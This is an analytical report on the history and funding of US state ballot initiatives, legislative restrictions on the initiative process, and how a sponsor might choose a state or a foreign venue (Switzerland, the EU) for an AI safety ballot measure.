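Sponsors of minimum wage increases lost two votes in 1996, in Missouri and Montana, and then won every vote until 2024. Labor unions and national progressive groups paid for many of these campaigns, and the Fairness Project helped draft the $15 measure that Nebraska voters approved in 2022. Sponsors favored states where the minimum wage was low and the legislature would not raise it. They chose an amount that suited local wages, phased it in over several years and then tied it to inflation.

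Voters in Alaska and Missouri approved minimum wage increases to $15 with paid sick leave in 2024, according to NPR Illinois (2024), while Massachusetts voters rejected a higher wage for tipped workers. California voters rejected an increase from $16 to $18, in a campaign funded largely by the investor Joe Sanberg. The vote was still too close to call nine days after the election (Rose Institute 2024), and the measure finished with 49.3 percent support. California was more liberal than most of the states that had approved increases, but it already had one of the highest minimum wages in the country, and many of its cities required more than $16, so voters had less to gain. They may also have worried more about prices.

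Oklahoma's defeat in June 2026 was wider, with about 55 percent of voters rejecting a $15 minimum wage by 2029. The measure lost even though the state still used the federal minimum of $7.25, so low-paid workers had a lot to gain, and supporters had collected nearly twice the signatures they needed, according to ABC News' *Oklahoma governor delays vote on minimum wage hike until 2026*.

The campaign blamed its loss on Governor Kevin Stitt, who put the measure on a June ballot, when fewer people vote. Small (2026), writing for an opposing think tank, replied in *Don’t blame the calendar for SQ 832’s defeat* that 630,488 people voted on the measure, more than in the June primaries of 2022 or 2024. But far more Oklahomans vote in November, so that comparison doesn't settle whether the June date hurt the measure. The date can't be the whole explanation, though, because the state's Medicaid measure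 narrowly passed in a June vote. Opponents of the wage measure also spent more than $2 million, according to CNBC reporting cited in Traders Union's *Oklahoma minimum wage increase faces ballot setback as voter resistance grows*.

### Cannabis

California's legislature passed medical cannabis bills in the mid-1990s, but Governor Pete Wilson vetoed them, so activists put Proposition 215 on the 1996 ballot. Three rich men from outside the movement paid for much of the campaign: financier George Soros, Peter Lewis, who ran the insurer Progressive, and University of Phoenix founder John Sperling. The measure passed with 56 percent of the vote, and the same donors then backed medical cannabis measures in several other states.

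Campaigners generally proposed legalizing medical use first and recreational use years later, once voters had some experience with legal cannabis. Colorado and Washington voters approved recreational use in 2012. Colorado's largest individual donor that year was Scott Banister, an internet businessman from San Francisco, according to High Country News.

Campaigns to legalize recreational cannabis have lost almost as often as they have won, and money has not reliably helped. In Oklahoma in 2023, supporters spent more than $4.9 million and opponents about $219,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oklahoma voters halt $4.9m push to legalize recreational marijuana*, but the measure lost heavily. The three recreational measures of 2024, in Florida, North Dakota and South Dakota, all failed. By then cannabis companies had replaced philanthropists as the biggest funders. Trulieve,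 a large Florida cannabis company, gave more than $140 million to the Florida measure, which won a majority but not the 60 percent it needed to pass.

Opponents have had no more success in reversing legalization. In November 2026 Massachusetts voters rejected a repeal of legal sales by about three to one. High Times' *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed* reports that spending on the question approached $6.5 million, of which the national group Smart Approaches to Marijuana gave more than $3.7 million through its political arm. Idaho voters also rejected, by about two to one, a measure to give the legislature sole power to legalize cannabis. Campaigners there had collected too few signatures that year to put a medical cannabis measure on the ballot.

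### Open primaries and ranked-choice voting

The open primaries these donors support put candidates from all parties on one ballot, and a fixed number advance to the general election. Under ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those votes to voters' next choices until someone has a majority. Alaska voters narrowly adopted both in 2020. Unite America and other national donors then tried to spread the idea. WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026) describes Unite America as a philanthropic venture fund.

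Supporters raised more than $100 million for the 2024 election reform measures. Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota rejected all of them, and Missouri voters banned ranked-choice voting, according to Ballotpedia's *State Ballot Measure Monthly* (2024). Voters in Washington, D.C., approved theirs. The defeat in Nevada was especially discouraging because voters there had approved the same text in 2022 and the state requires two approvals.

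The donors backed measures in a variety of states and adapted the design to each. Some measures combined open primaries with ranked-choice voting, as in Alaska, while others proposed only one of the two. Neither version did well, so drafting was probably not the main problem.

In 2026 election reformers tried a simpler proposal in Massachusetts that would have sent the top two candidates to the general election. Supporters had spent $4 million by late October and opponents about $50,000 (NEPM, *What you need to know about Question 3*, 2026). The campaign called the proposal "Massachusetts-grown," but its top donors had funded similar efforts around the country for years (Lisinski, *Backers of primary election overhaul say the proposal is 'Massachusetts-grown,'* 2026). Both state parties opposed it, and voters rejected it. Jim Sturgis, who directs the Pioneer Institute, a Boston think tank,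 overstated the lesson when he concluded that "money does not buy you votes" (Boston 25 News, *Massachusetts voters weigh in on 9 ballot questions*), since the measure might have lost by more without the money.

The program has done better at defending a system that voters already use. Alaska voters rejected a repeal of theirs by 743 votes in 2024. They rejected a second attempt in 2026, with 53.5 percent against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026). Defenders had raised $10.4 million by late October. The repeal campaign had raised nearly $2.6 million, including $1.5 million that Elon Musk gave to its main funder, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026).

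### Little effect on federal law

These campaigns give donors little reason to hope that Congress will follow state measures. In November 2006 voters in six states raised their minimum wages, and Congress raised the federal one the next May. But Democrats had just won Congress on a promise to do so, and the federal minimum has stayed at $7.25 since 2009 despite many state victories.

Congress has not legalized cannabis in the thirty years since Proposition 215, but since late 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to block state medical cannabis laws. That is a modest result for nearly two decades of state votes, though it protects the laws they produced. State AI laws might need similar protection.

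Medicaid expansion was already federal law, so the campaigns could only bring it to more states, though they may also have made it harder to repeal. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed Medicaid cuts in 2025 partly because his state's voters had chosen expansion, but he then voted for a budget law that added work requirements and cut Medicaid spending.

### What separated winners from losers

Support before the campaign explains more of these results than anything else. Medicaid expansion and higher wages were popular, often among Republicans too, before anyone advertised. In Arkansas, only 38 percent of likely voters supported medical cannabis in mid-October 2012. After heavy spending by supporters, the measure still lost with 48.6 percent of the vote, High Country News found.

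A measure with an early majority can still lose if rich opponents campaign against it. High Country News also describes California's 2012 initiative to label genetically modified food, which led by three to one in early October but lost after opponents spent $45.6 million to supporters' $8.7 million. It resembles an AI safety campaign more than most of the cases above do, because it would have placed a technical duty on large companies and concerned a risk that scientists disputed.

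As with the animal welfare measures, high win rates also reflect which campaigns sponsors choose to attempt. In *People-Powered Ballot Measures Help Fulfill the ACA's Promise*, the Fairness Project claimed 23 wins in 24 campaigns on all subjects before South Dakota's vote, but it had avoided Medicaid campaigns in difficult states such as Florida.

It seems to help if voters can picture the benefit. People know what a doctor's visit or a raise is worth, while the case for open primaries depends on predictions about how politicians will behave. But North Dakota's 2026 measure on free school meals lost by 2,889 votes, according to IBTimes UK's *North Dakota Rejects Universal Free School Meals*, even though the benefit was very easy to picture, the Fairness Project was among the biggest donors, and no opposing committee had registered by May. Governor Kelly Armstrong had argued against writing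 a permanent spending requirement into the constitution. Unlike with Medicaid, the state would have paid most of the cost itself.

Reusing a tested text saves legal work and gives campaigners results to point to, but it doesn't reliably win votes. Recreational cannabis and open primaries have both lost even though other states had working models. The advantage may be speed. On the night Maine voted on Medicaid expansion, a Nebraska state senator announced that he would propose it in his state, and he then worked with people from the Maine campaign, according to *MEDICAID EXPANSION*, a study of the Nebraska effort.

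Repeating a failed campaign has a mixed record as well. Florida's medical cannabis amendment fell short with 58 percent in 2014 and passed with 71 percent in 2016, and Arkansas approved medical cannabis four years after rejecting it. But in South Dakota, a court voided the recreational cannabis measure that 54 percent of voters approved in 2020, and support fell to 47 percent in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. Support in North Dakota rose from 41 to 45 to 47 percent over three attempts, but all three lost. A second attempt makes sense when opinion is already moving toward the measure.

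Ballot measures can also lose to opponents with little money, as cannabis legalization did in Oklahoma and open primaries did in Massachusetts. Opposition from politicians may have mattered more than advertising in those contests, although Maine voters approved Medicaid expansion despite Governor LePage's opposition.

Montana's Medicaid measure was the only one that gave a rich industry a strong reason to fight it, and the only one that lost. Hospitals stood to gain from expansion and often helped pay for the campaigns. An AI safety measure would probably face opposition from a rich industry, as Montana's did, and have no ally like the hospitals.

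## Choosing a state, and how legislatures restrict initiatives

The Medicaid and minimum wage campaigns succeeded in large part because they chose their states carefully, and the sponsor of an AI safety initiative has at least as many factors to consider. It needs a state whose laws can apply to AI developers, a signature requirement it can afford, a vote threshold it can meet and some protection against repeal. The price of advertising, voters' opinions of AI, and the attitudes of the governor and the courts also matter.

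### Eight states compared

The signature numbers below come from Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure petition deadlines and requirements, 2026*. The due dates are for the election of November 7, 2028, calculated under the 2026 rules.

| State | Signatures, statute | Signatures, amendment | Statute signatures due | Route for a statute | Legislature's power over a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 546,651 | 874,641 | Verified by June 29, 2028 | Direct | Only what the initiative permits |
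| Washington | 308,911 | Not allowed | Early July 2028, or late December 2027 if indirect | Direct or indirect | Two thirds for two years, then simple majority |
| Oregon | 117,173 | 156,231 | Early July 2028 | Direct | Simple majority |
| Colorado | 124,238 | 124,238 | Early August 2028 | Direct | Simple majority |
| Arizona | 255,949 | 383,923 | Early July 2028 | Direct | Three quarters, to further its purpose |
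| Michigan | 356,958 | 446,198 | Late May 2028 | Indirect | Three quarters |
| Ohio | 124,046, then 124,046 more | 413,487 | Late December 2027, then early July 2028 | Indirect | Simple majority |
| Massachusetts | 74,574, then 12,429 more | 74,574 | Mid-November 2027, then late June 2028 | Indirect | Simple majority |

These numbers will change before 2028 in every state except Washington, because the other seven base them on races held in November 2026. California's statute requirement will rise to about 665,600.

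New York and Texas are missing because neither has a statewide initiative process. Their voters decide only questions that the legislature refers to them or the state constitution requires. Some Texas cities allow local initiatives, but a city ordinance would do little to constrain a national company.

Collecting signatures costs far more in California than in any other state. The next table multiplies the number of signatures each state requires for a statute in 2026 by $22, the cost per required signature in the earlier California budget.

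| State | Estimated signature drive | Vote needed to pass a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $1.9 million | A majority that equals at least 30% of all ballots cast |
| Oregon | $2.6 million | Majority |
| Colorado | $2.7 million | Majority |
| Ohio | $5.5 million | Majority |
| Arizona | $5.6 million | Majority, or 60% if it approves a tax |
| Washington | $6.8 million | Majority, if at least a third of the election's voters vote on it |
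| Michigan | $7.9 million | Majority |
| California | $12.0 million | Majority |

The actual cost of collecting signatures would vary with state rules. Oregon bans payment per signature, Ohio requires signatures from at least 44 of its 88 counties, and Massachusetts lets no county supply more than a quarter of the total. Arizona's requirement that tax measures win 60 percent of the vote could apply to an AI measure that charged developers for the cost of regulating them, if a court ruled that the charge was a tax.

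Advertising costs depend on which television stations a campaign has to use. Denver stations reach most of Colorado's voters, which keeps a campaign there simple. Boston stations also reach southern New Hampshire, so a Massachusetts sponsor would pay to reach people who can't vote on the measure. Arizona and Michigan have been presidential battlegrounds, so presidential campaigns would probably bid up the price of airtime there in the autumn of 2028.

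There is little evidence of voters' opinions, because no state has yet voted on rules for AI models. The closest votes concern data centers. At least 38 jurisdictions voted on them in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights* (2026). At least twelve limited the size of data centers, six others banned them, and only one community voted in favor of them. Ohio had 21 such measures. However, people may oppose a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no view on safety tests for models.

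A state's party loyalties are also a poor guide to how it will vote on an initiative. California rejected the billionaire tax in a year of large Democratic gains, and the political scientist Christian Grose told Jefferson Public Radio's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) that the state's voters are sometimes more conservative on propositions than on candidates. Rob Stutzman, a Republican consultant, said this is because a measure concerns one policy and has no party label, while voters also consider a candidate's record and character. A sponsor should poll in each state on its list and not assume that liberal states will favor regulation.

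Governors in these eight states cannot veto an initiative that voters have approved, but they do appoint regulators and sign later amendments. Seven of the eight states elected a governor in November 2026, so a sponsor can find out what the winners think about AI before filing.

The state also determines which federal appeals court hears a challenge. Washington, Oregon and Arizona share the Ninth Circuit with California, so its rulings against compelled opinions and content assessments would apply there too. Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan and Ohio belong to other circuits, whose judges could decide the same questions differently.

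### When a small state's law binds a developer elsewhere

A state can set conditions on products that companies sell to its residents, as California did with pork from other states. Oregon could require any developer that offers a frontier model to Oregonians to test the model and publish the results. Most developers offer the same model everywhere, so a test done for Oregon would also cover the model used in the rest of the country.

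The developer could instead stop serving Oregon. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year in the United States and complying would cost $20 million a year. Oregon has about 1.2 percent of the country's people, so leaving would cost roughly $120 million a year in revenue, and the developer would probably comply. Wyoming has less than 0.2 percent, worth about $17 million, so the developer might leave. California's market, worth more than $1 billion, is far larger than needed to make complying worthwhile at that cost, which weakens the case for paying California's campaign prices.

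Even in a state large enough to matter, a law based on sales would miss some of what worries AI safety donors:

- A company could train a dangerous model in another state and use it only internally. California could try to regulate that conduct directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Washington could do the same with Microsoft and Amazon.
- A developer could publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) for anyone to download and do no business in the state. Courts there might have no power over it.
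- If the law required a feature, such as parental controls, the company could provide it only to that state's residents. Subaru and Kia did something similar in Massachusetts when they switched off telematics in cars sold there.

A company could also campaign against an initiative by threatening to leave the state. "Vote yes and lose your chatbot" is easy to understand, and voters in a small state have more reason to believe it than voters in California.

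### How legislatures make initiatives harder

Sponsors should expect the rules to change while they prepare an initiative. Legislators in many states have tightened those rules since 2020, mainly in Republican-controlled states where voters had approved abortion rights or Medicaid expansion.

In the best-known attempt to raise the threshold, Ohio's legislature scheduled a special election for August 8, 2023 on a constitutional amendment that would have required 60 percent of the vote for all future amendments. It would also have required petitions to collect signatures from all 88 counties instead of 44. Voters rejected it 57 to 43. Three months later they added abortion rights to the constitution with about 57 percent, less than the proposal would have required. The proposal covered only amendments, so an AI statute would not have needed 60 percent.

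A rule requiring 60 percent of the vote would have stopped six of the seven successful Medicaid campaigns. In *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, DeCock (2026) found that no measure South Dakota voters had passed in the past five years reached 60 percent.

Florida's 2025 law, HB 1205, restricted petition drives. It gave campaigns 10 days, down from 30, to deliver each signed form to election officials. It barred noncitizens and people from other states from circulating petitions. Anyone who collects more than 25 forms from people outside their family, including a volunteer, must register with the state. A campaign for Medicaid expansion postponed its measure from 2026 to 2028 after the law passed.

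Arkansas went further in 2025 with a package of laws that require a circulator to check each voter's photo identification, warn that petition fraud is a crime, and watch the voter read the ballot title or hear it read aloud. A 450-word title takes about three minutes to read aloud, so a circulator who had to read it to each signer could collect at most 20 signatures an hour. The League of Women Voters of Arkansas sued to overturn several of the laws. In 2023 the state had already raised the number of counties that must supply signatures from 15 to 50 of its 75.

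Another of the Arkansas laws requires a ballot title to score no higher than eighth grade on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Requires safety tests for artificial intelligence models" has seven words and 16 syllables, so it scores about 14, a college level. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "AI" leaves six words and 10 syllables and lowers the score to about 6. A real title would have to explain much more, and longer sentences raise the score.

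Legislators have also tried to shorten the time for collecting signatures. In 2025 the South Dakota legislature moved the filing deadline from May to February of the election year. A federal judge blocked the change, and the 2026 deadline was May 5.

Officials can do as much damage through ballot wording. In 2024 the Ohio Ballot Board, which writes the state's ballot language, told voters that a measure creating a citizens' redistricting commission would require the commission to gerrymander, although its sponsors had written it to end gerrymandering. The state supreme court ordered only small changes to the wording, and the measure lost with about 46 percent of the vote.

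Missouri's legislature undid much of a ballot initiative within a year of its passage. In November 2024, about 58 percent of voters approved Proposition A, which raised the minimum wage and required employers to provide paid sick leave. Workers began earning the leave on May 1, 2025. That same month, legislators voted to repeal the leave requirement and the minimum wage's future inflation adjustments, and the repeal took effect on August 28. Because Proposition A was an initiated statute, the repeal needed only simple majorities and the governor's signature.

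### The nine votes of 2026

According to Ballotpedia (2026), voters in seven states decided nine measures on the initiative process in 2026, the most in any year this century. Most of the descriptions and results below come from Edwards's *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*.

| State and measure | What it would do | Month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota Measure 1 | Limit constitutional amendments to a single subject | June | Approved, 66% |
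| Missouri Amendment 4 | Require a majority in every congressional district for citizens' amendments | August | Rejected, more than four to one |
| California Proposition 43 | Require two thirds for citizens' local special taxes | November | Rejected |
| Idaho HJR 4 | Let only the legislature legalize cannabis and other psychoactive drugs | November | Rejected, about two to one |
| North Dakota Measure 1 (a separate measure) | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | November | Rejected |
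| South Dakota Amendment L | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | November | Rejected |
| Utah Amendment B | Require 60% for initiatives that create or raise taxes | November | Rejected |
| Missouri Amendment 6 | Protect the process and voter-approved laws from the legislature | November | Approved, nearly 60% |
| Montana CI-133 | Make the initiative a fundamental right | November | Approved, about 65% |

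Missouri's Amendment 4 would have let a majority of voters in any one of the state's eight congressional districts, or about 6 percent of voters statewide, defeat an amendment that everyone else supported.

Legislatures placed all five of the November restrictions on the ballot, while citizens' petitions produced both protective measures. California's was a special case because the legislature put Proposition 43 forward in its June deal with the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association. Yu (2026), in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, traces the dispute to a 2017 state supreme court ruling that an existing two-thirds rule covered taxes proposed by local officials. Courts and cities then let citizens' tax measures pass by simple majority.

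Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*, concluded that such restrictions usually do badly when legislators have to put them on the ballot. The longer record is less one-sided. By Edwards's count, voters approved 17 of 39 restrictions between 2000 and August 2026, and adding the November defeats makes it 17 of 44, or 39 percent. Voters also can't reject restrictions that legislators pass as ordinary laws, as in Florida and Arkansas.

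The Missouri and Montana amendments address that gap by making the initiative a fundamental right. Courts must therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review, to laws that burden it. The state normally has to show that it has a compelling reason for such a law and that the law goes no further than necessary. Legal scholar Derek Clinger explained in Sabino (2026), *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach*, that campaigns could use this standard to challenge new hurdles. Opponents of Montana's CI-133 argued that it was unnecessary and would muddle the process, according to O'Brien (2026), *Ballot measures pass with overwhelming support*.

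Missouri's amendment also protects laws that voters pass. Legislators now need 80 percent of both houses to propose a change to a voter-approved measure, and voters must then approve the change (Kohler 2026, *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led*). The rule covers measures approved since 2010, but it is unclear whether it revives the sick leave law, which legislators had already repealed. Organizers told Kohler that some volunteers were still angry that legislators had weakened voter-approved limits on puppy mills in 2011, a year after the vote.

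Courts may strike down some or all of the amendment. Stella's *Missouri voters enact landmark direct democracy protections after GOP crackdown* (2026) reports that Lieutenant Governor David Wasinger expected a court challenge. KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026) identifies the amendment's retroactive reach to 2010 as a likely target.

Montana voters also passed I-194, which bars "artificial persons" from contributing to candidates, parties and ballot issues (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). If courts uphold it, neither an AI company nor a donor's 501(c)(4) could give to a Montana initiative campaign. The measure appears to conflict with the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling that companies may spend on ballot measures, so a sponsor shouldn't plan on it lasting.

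### Fraud, outside money and complexity

Legislators who tighten the rules often cite fraud, and they have some evidence. Circulators paid by the signature have a reason to invent names, and in 2022 Michigan officials found that 36 circulators had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures for candidates. Several candidates for governor lost their places on the ballot. But the officials caught the fraud with existing checks. Requiring signers to show photo identification would address forgery directly, whereas a ten-day delivery deadline mostly penalizes campaigns that are slow or short of staff.

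Another complaint is that rich outsiders use states where campaigns are cheap to write other people's laws. Braxton Mitchell, who sponsored Montana's laws against foreign funding and on where circulators live, said they promoted transparency. The complaint is often selective. For example, Richard Uihlein, an Illinois businessman, was the main funder of Ohio's 2023 attempt to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments. The complaint would still hurt an AI safety campaign in Oregon or Missouri if most of its money came from San Francisco. Local donors and a local proponent would help, but disclosure rules would show voters where most of the money came from.

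Legislators also argue that voters can't study a complicated text and that constitutions should not fill up with ordinary policy, often citing Florida's amendment on pregnant pigs. The second argument seems the best reason for a higher threshold on amendments, and the 2026 proposals in North and South Dakota applied that threshold to the legislature's amendments as well as citizens'. Opponents reply that a supermajority rule lets a minority overrule the majority. CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects* reports that, in the debate over Proposition 43, they said just over a third of voters could block what nearly 67 percent wanted.

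Complexity is a fair objection to an AI measure, but a higher threshold doesn't simplify the text. Public hearings before the vote would address the objection better, and the indirect process provides them by sending the text to the legislature first. A sponsor who expects this criticism could choose a state with that process.

### Three goals, three rankings

| Goal | First choice | Second | Third |
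|---|---|---|---|
| A binding law that lasts | California | Arizona | Missouri |
| A cheap test of whether voters will approve AI rules | Oregon | Colorado | Massachusetts |
| A threat to bargain with | California | Massachusetts | Michigan |

California is the best choice for a lasting law despite its cost, because the sponsor writes the amendment clause and can let legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it. The state can also regulate developers' internal work. Arizona costs about half as much and protects initiatives well, but even amendments that improve a law need a three-quarters vote in each house. Missouri required only 106,384 signatures for a statute in 2026, which would cost about $2.3 million at the same price per signature. If Amendment 6 stands, Missouri will protect initiatives the most of the three states, probably too much for an AI law. Correcting an obsolete definition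 would take an 80 percent vote in both houses and another statewide vote, so a Missouri measure would have to leave its technical details to an agency.

Protection from repeal matters much less for a test campaign. Oregon has a direct vote and a small signature requirement, and the 2008 experiment with campaign mail suggests that inexpensive leaflets can move votes there. A campaign in Colorado would cost about the same, but the state had an unusually large number of initiatives in 2026, and a similar number in 2028 would make circulators more expensive. Massachusetts would be cheaper still, but the sponsor would have to file by August 2027 and give the legislature several months to act.

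A test campaign in Oregon may not stay cheap if the measure covers every model offered in the state, because $50 million from AI companies would buy much more opposition campaigning there than in California. The companies might not oppose a narrow measure, but winning without opposition would show little about how a stronger measure would do. A sponsor who only wants to know what voters think should start with a poll.

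To bargain, a sponsor needs legislators who can pass a law and a formal opportunity to withdraw the initiative. California has both, and developers have the most to lose there. In Massachusetts, the legislature considers the text between the two rounds of signatures, which gives the sides a chance to negotiate. In 2018, unions and community groups had petitions for a $15 minimum wage and paid family leave, while retailers had one to cut the sales tax. Legislators passed a law that raised the minimum wage to $15 and created paid leave, and both sides dropped their measures. At $22 a signature, the first round in Massachusetts would cost about $1.6 million, roughly a ninth of the cost of a 2028 signature drive in California.

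Michigan suits a sponsor whose main obstacle is the governor, because the legislature can adopt an initiative and the governor can't veto it. But an adopted initiative has less protection than one voters approve. In 2018 Michigan legislators adopted initiatives on wages and sick leave, which kept them off the ballot, and then weakened both within months. The state supreme court ruled in 2024 that they could not do this in the same legislative session, but a later legislature can still amend an adopted initiative by simple majority.

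## Initiatives and referendums outside the United States

Donors can also support initiatives abroad. Switzerland and Taiwan let citizens force a national vote on their own proposals. The European Union lets a million citizens demand a reply from the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws.

| | Switzerland | European Union | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.5% of voters, about 290,000 |
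| Time to collect them | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| What citizens can propose | A constitutional amendment | A request for an EU law | The principles of a law, a major policy, or a law's repeal |
| Test for success | A majority of voters and of cantons | Minimum numbers in at least seven countries | More yes than no votes, with yes votes from 25% of eligible voters |
| Effect | Binding, but parliament writes the details | The Commission must reply | Binding, but open to change after two years |

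### How a Swiss initiative works

1. Committee: between 7 and 27 Swiss voters sponsor the text, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which checks the signature form and translates the text.
2. Signatures: the committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures on paper.
3. Review: the Federal Council (the national government) recommends a position. Parliament can reject an invalid initiative but cannot rewrite it.
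4. Counter-proposal: parliament may put a rival amendment on the same ballot or pass an ordinary law as an alternative.
5. Withdrawal: a majority of the committee may withdraw the initiative until the government sets a date for the vote.
6. Vote: the amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states.

A Swiss federal initiative can only amend the constitution, so sponsors of an AI safety initiative would have to state general duties and leave parliament to turn them into law. Parliament can then weaken those duties. In 2014 voters narrowly approved annual quotas on immigration, but the law parliament passed two years later contained none. Swiss courts must apply federal laws even if they conflict with the constitution, so the sponsors could not sue to get the quotas.

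The Swiss study of campaign spending found that most initiatives fail. Sponsors often gain more from a counter-proposal. In 2014 Guido Fluri, a Swiss entrepreneur, filed an initiative demanding 500 million francs for people whom the authorities had forced into institutions or farm labor as children. Parliament agreed to a 300 million franc fund instead, and the sponsors withdrew the initiative.

Switzerland's signature requirement is lower than Oregon's for a statute, and sponsors may pay for signatures. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament refused to ban paid signature collection (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums*, 2026). But officials have tightened their checks for forgeries, and Bernet (2026), in *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*, reported a claim that the new checks had removed 10,000 signatures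 that would once have counted. Even fashionable causes can fail to collect enough signatures, as an initiative to make the Swiss central bank hold bitcoin did in June 2026 (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für eine finanziell starke, souveräne und verantwortungsvolle Schweiz (Bitcoin-Initiative)» Fristablauf*, 2026).

Swiss law bars foreign donations to campaigns that spend more than 50,000 francs on a national vote, but it doesn't treat gifts from Swiss citizens abroad as foreign. A Swiss engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could therefore give to such a campaign but not to a Californian one. Most other AI donors in California could give only to the Californian one.

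### Swiss votes on electronic identity, farming and aid

Swiss citizens can also force a veto referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. Opponents used this against a 2019 law that would have let private companies issue officially recognized electronic identities. In March 2021, 64.4 percent of voters rejected it. Parliament then passed a version in which the state issues the identity and its use is voluntary. Opponents forced a second vote in September 2025, and 50.4 percent of voters approved the law.

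The first vote suggests that voters objected to who controlled the technology, since many of them supported it after a redesign. It also shows how easily a small group can delay a technology law, and an AI law passed by parliament would face the same risk.

In September 2022, 62.9 percent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming. Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy group with roots in effective altruism, led the alliance behind it. The initiative would have given farmers up to 25 years to meet organic standards and applied the same standards to imports. Only the canton of Basel-Stadt voted in favor. The Federal Council had suggested a milder amendment, but parliament refused to put it on the ballot, so sponsors can't count on a counter-proposal.

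The Effective Altruism Foundation did better with a local initiative in Zurich. In 2016 it proposed that the city give 1 percent of its budget to highly effective global health charities, which would have raised the city's aid spending from about $2.5 million a year to $87 million. The first reactions were negative, according to Rethink Priorities, so the foundation negotiated a counter-proposal with the city council. It added about $5 million a year and required the city to base its grants on evidence of cost-effectiveness. In November 2019, 70 percent of voters approved it.

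The foundation got about 6 percent of the increase it had asked for, but at very low cost. It estimated its direct costs at about $25,000 and the value of its time at about $190,000. These figures come from one city and a proposal that cost no industry any money, so they are a poor guide to a national vote on AI.

### The Swiss Internet Initiative

The most relevant proposal abroad is the Swiss Internet Initiative, which the Guido Fluri Foundation launched in March 2026. Its committee has until September 3, 2027 to collect the required signatures. Politicians from six parties on the left and right support it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. That breadth could help, because party support matters a lot in Swiss votes.

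The official text, Internet-Initiative's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum»* (2026), covers online platforms, search engines and providers that generate content with AI. They would have to:

- protect people from violations of their fundamental rights
- prevent the spread of content that contains sexualized violence or that incites or glorifies violence
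- limit systemic risks of manipulation in democratic decisions, such as disinformation
- protect the public from cybercrime

Providers would also have to examine complaints for free, act on them and report publicly. The text doesn't mention safety tests or loss of control. The cybercrime clause comes closest to the concerns of AI safety donors, because parliament could use it to require safeguards against models that help with hacking.

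If the initiative qualifies, the vote may still be years away. The factory farming initiative reached voters three years after its sponsors filed the signatures. If this one takes as long and its committee uses the full collection period, Switzerland would vote in 2030. Parliament could act earlier by passing a law as a counter-proposal. The government has been preparing AI legislation since early 2025, which would give parliament a bill to build on.

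A second initiative, which the Swiss Digital Pact association launched in June 2026, would require the government to set security rules for everyone active in the country's digital space. Its deadline is December 2, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss people's initiative calls for digital security*. The initiative concerns data and digital security in general, so any effect on AI developers would depend on how parliament wrote the rules.

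### The European Citizens' Initiative

A European initiative needs at least seven organizers from seven EU countries. The Commission first checks whether the request is legally admissible. The organizers then have six months to start a 12-month collection period. They need a million valid signatures and must reach a national minimum (about 69,000 in Germany and 4,300 in Malta) in at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must decide what action to take, if any, and explain its decision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes formal step on basic income bid amid AI-driven job fears*.

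Supporters can sign online, so a popular cause may not need paid circulators. A campaign to stop publishers from disabling video games they had sold collected about 1.45 million signatures by July 2025, and nearly 1.3 million were valid. The European Commission counted it as the fourteenth successful initiative. By October 2026 the Commission had registered 136, so about one in ten had succeeded.

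The rules for European initiatives require organizers to disclose sponsors who give more than €500 but, unlike Swiss law, contain no general ban on foreign money. An American donor could therefore fund an initiative openly.

An initiative to ban mass surveillance with biometric data, such as facial recognition, collected only 78,092 signatures by its 2022 deadline, according to citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs*. Two years later, the EU's AI Act restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. So few signatures can hardly explain the restriction. The groups behind the initiative also lobbied legislators directly, which probably mattered more.

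The campaign against caged farming collected nearly 1.4 million signatures but has not yet led to a law. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, then missed the deadline. The organizers sued in March 2024. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving citizens a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The ruling requires a timetable but not a ban.

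The Commission had already announced new rules for hens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits. Alberto Alemanno, whose organization The Good Lobby represented a group supporting the lawsuit, called the initiative the only one to win a full commitment from the Commission. If he is right, the most successful initiative so far has not yet led to a ban after eight years of campaigning and a court case.

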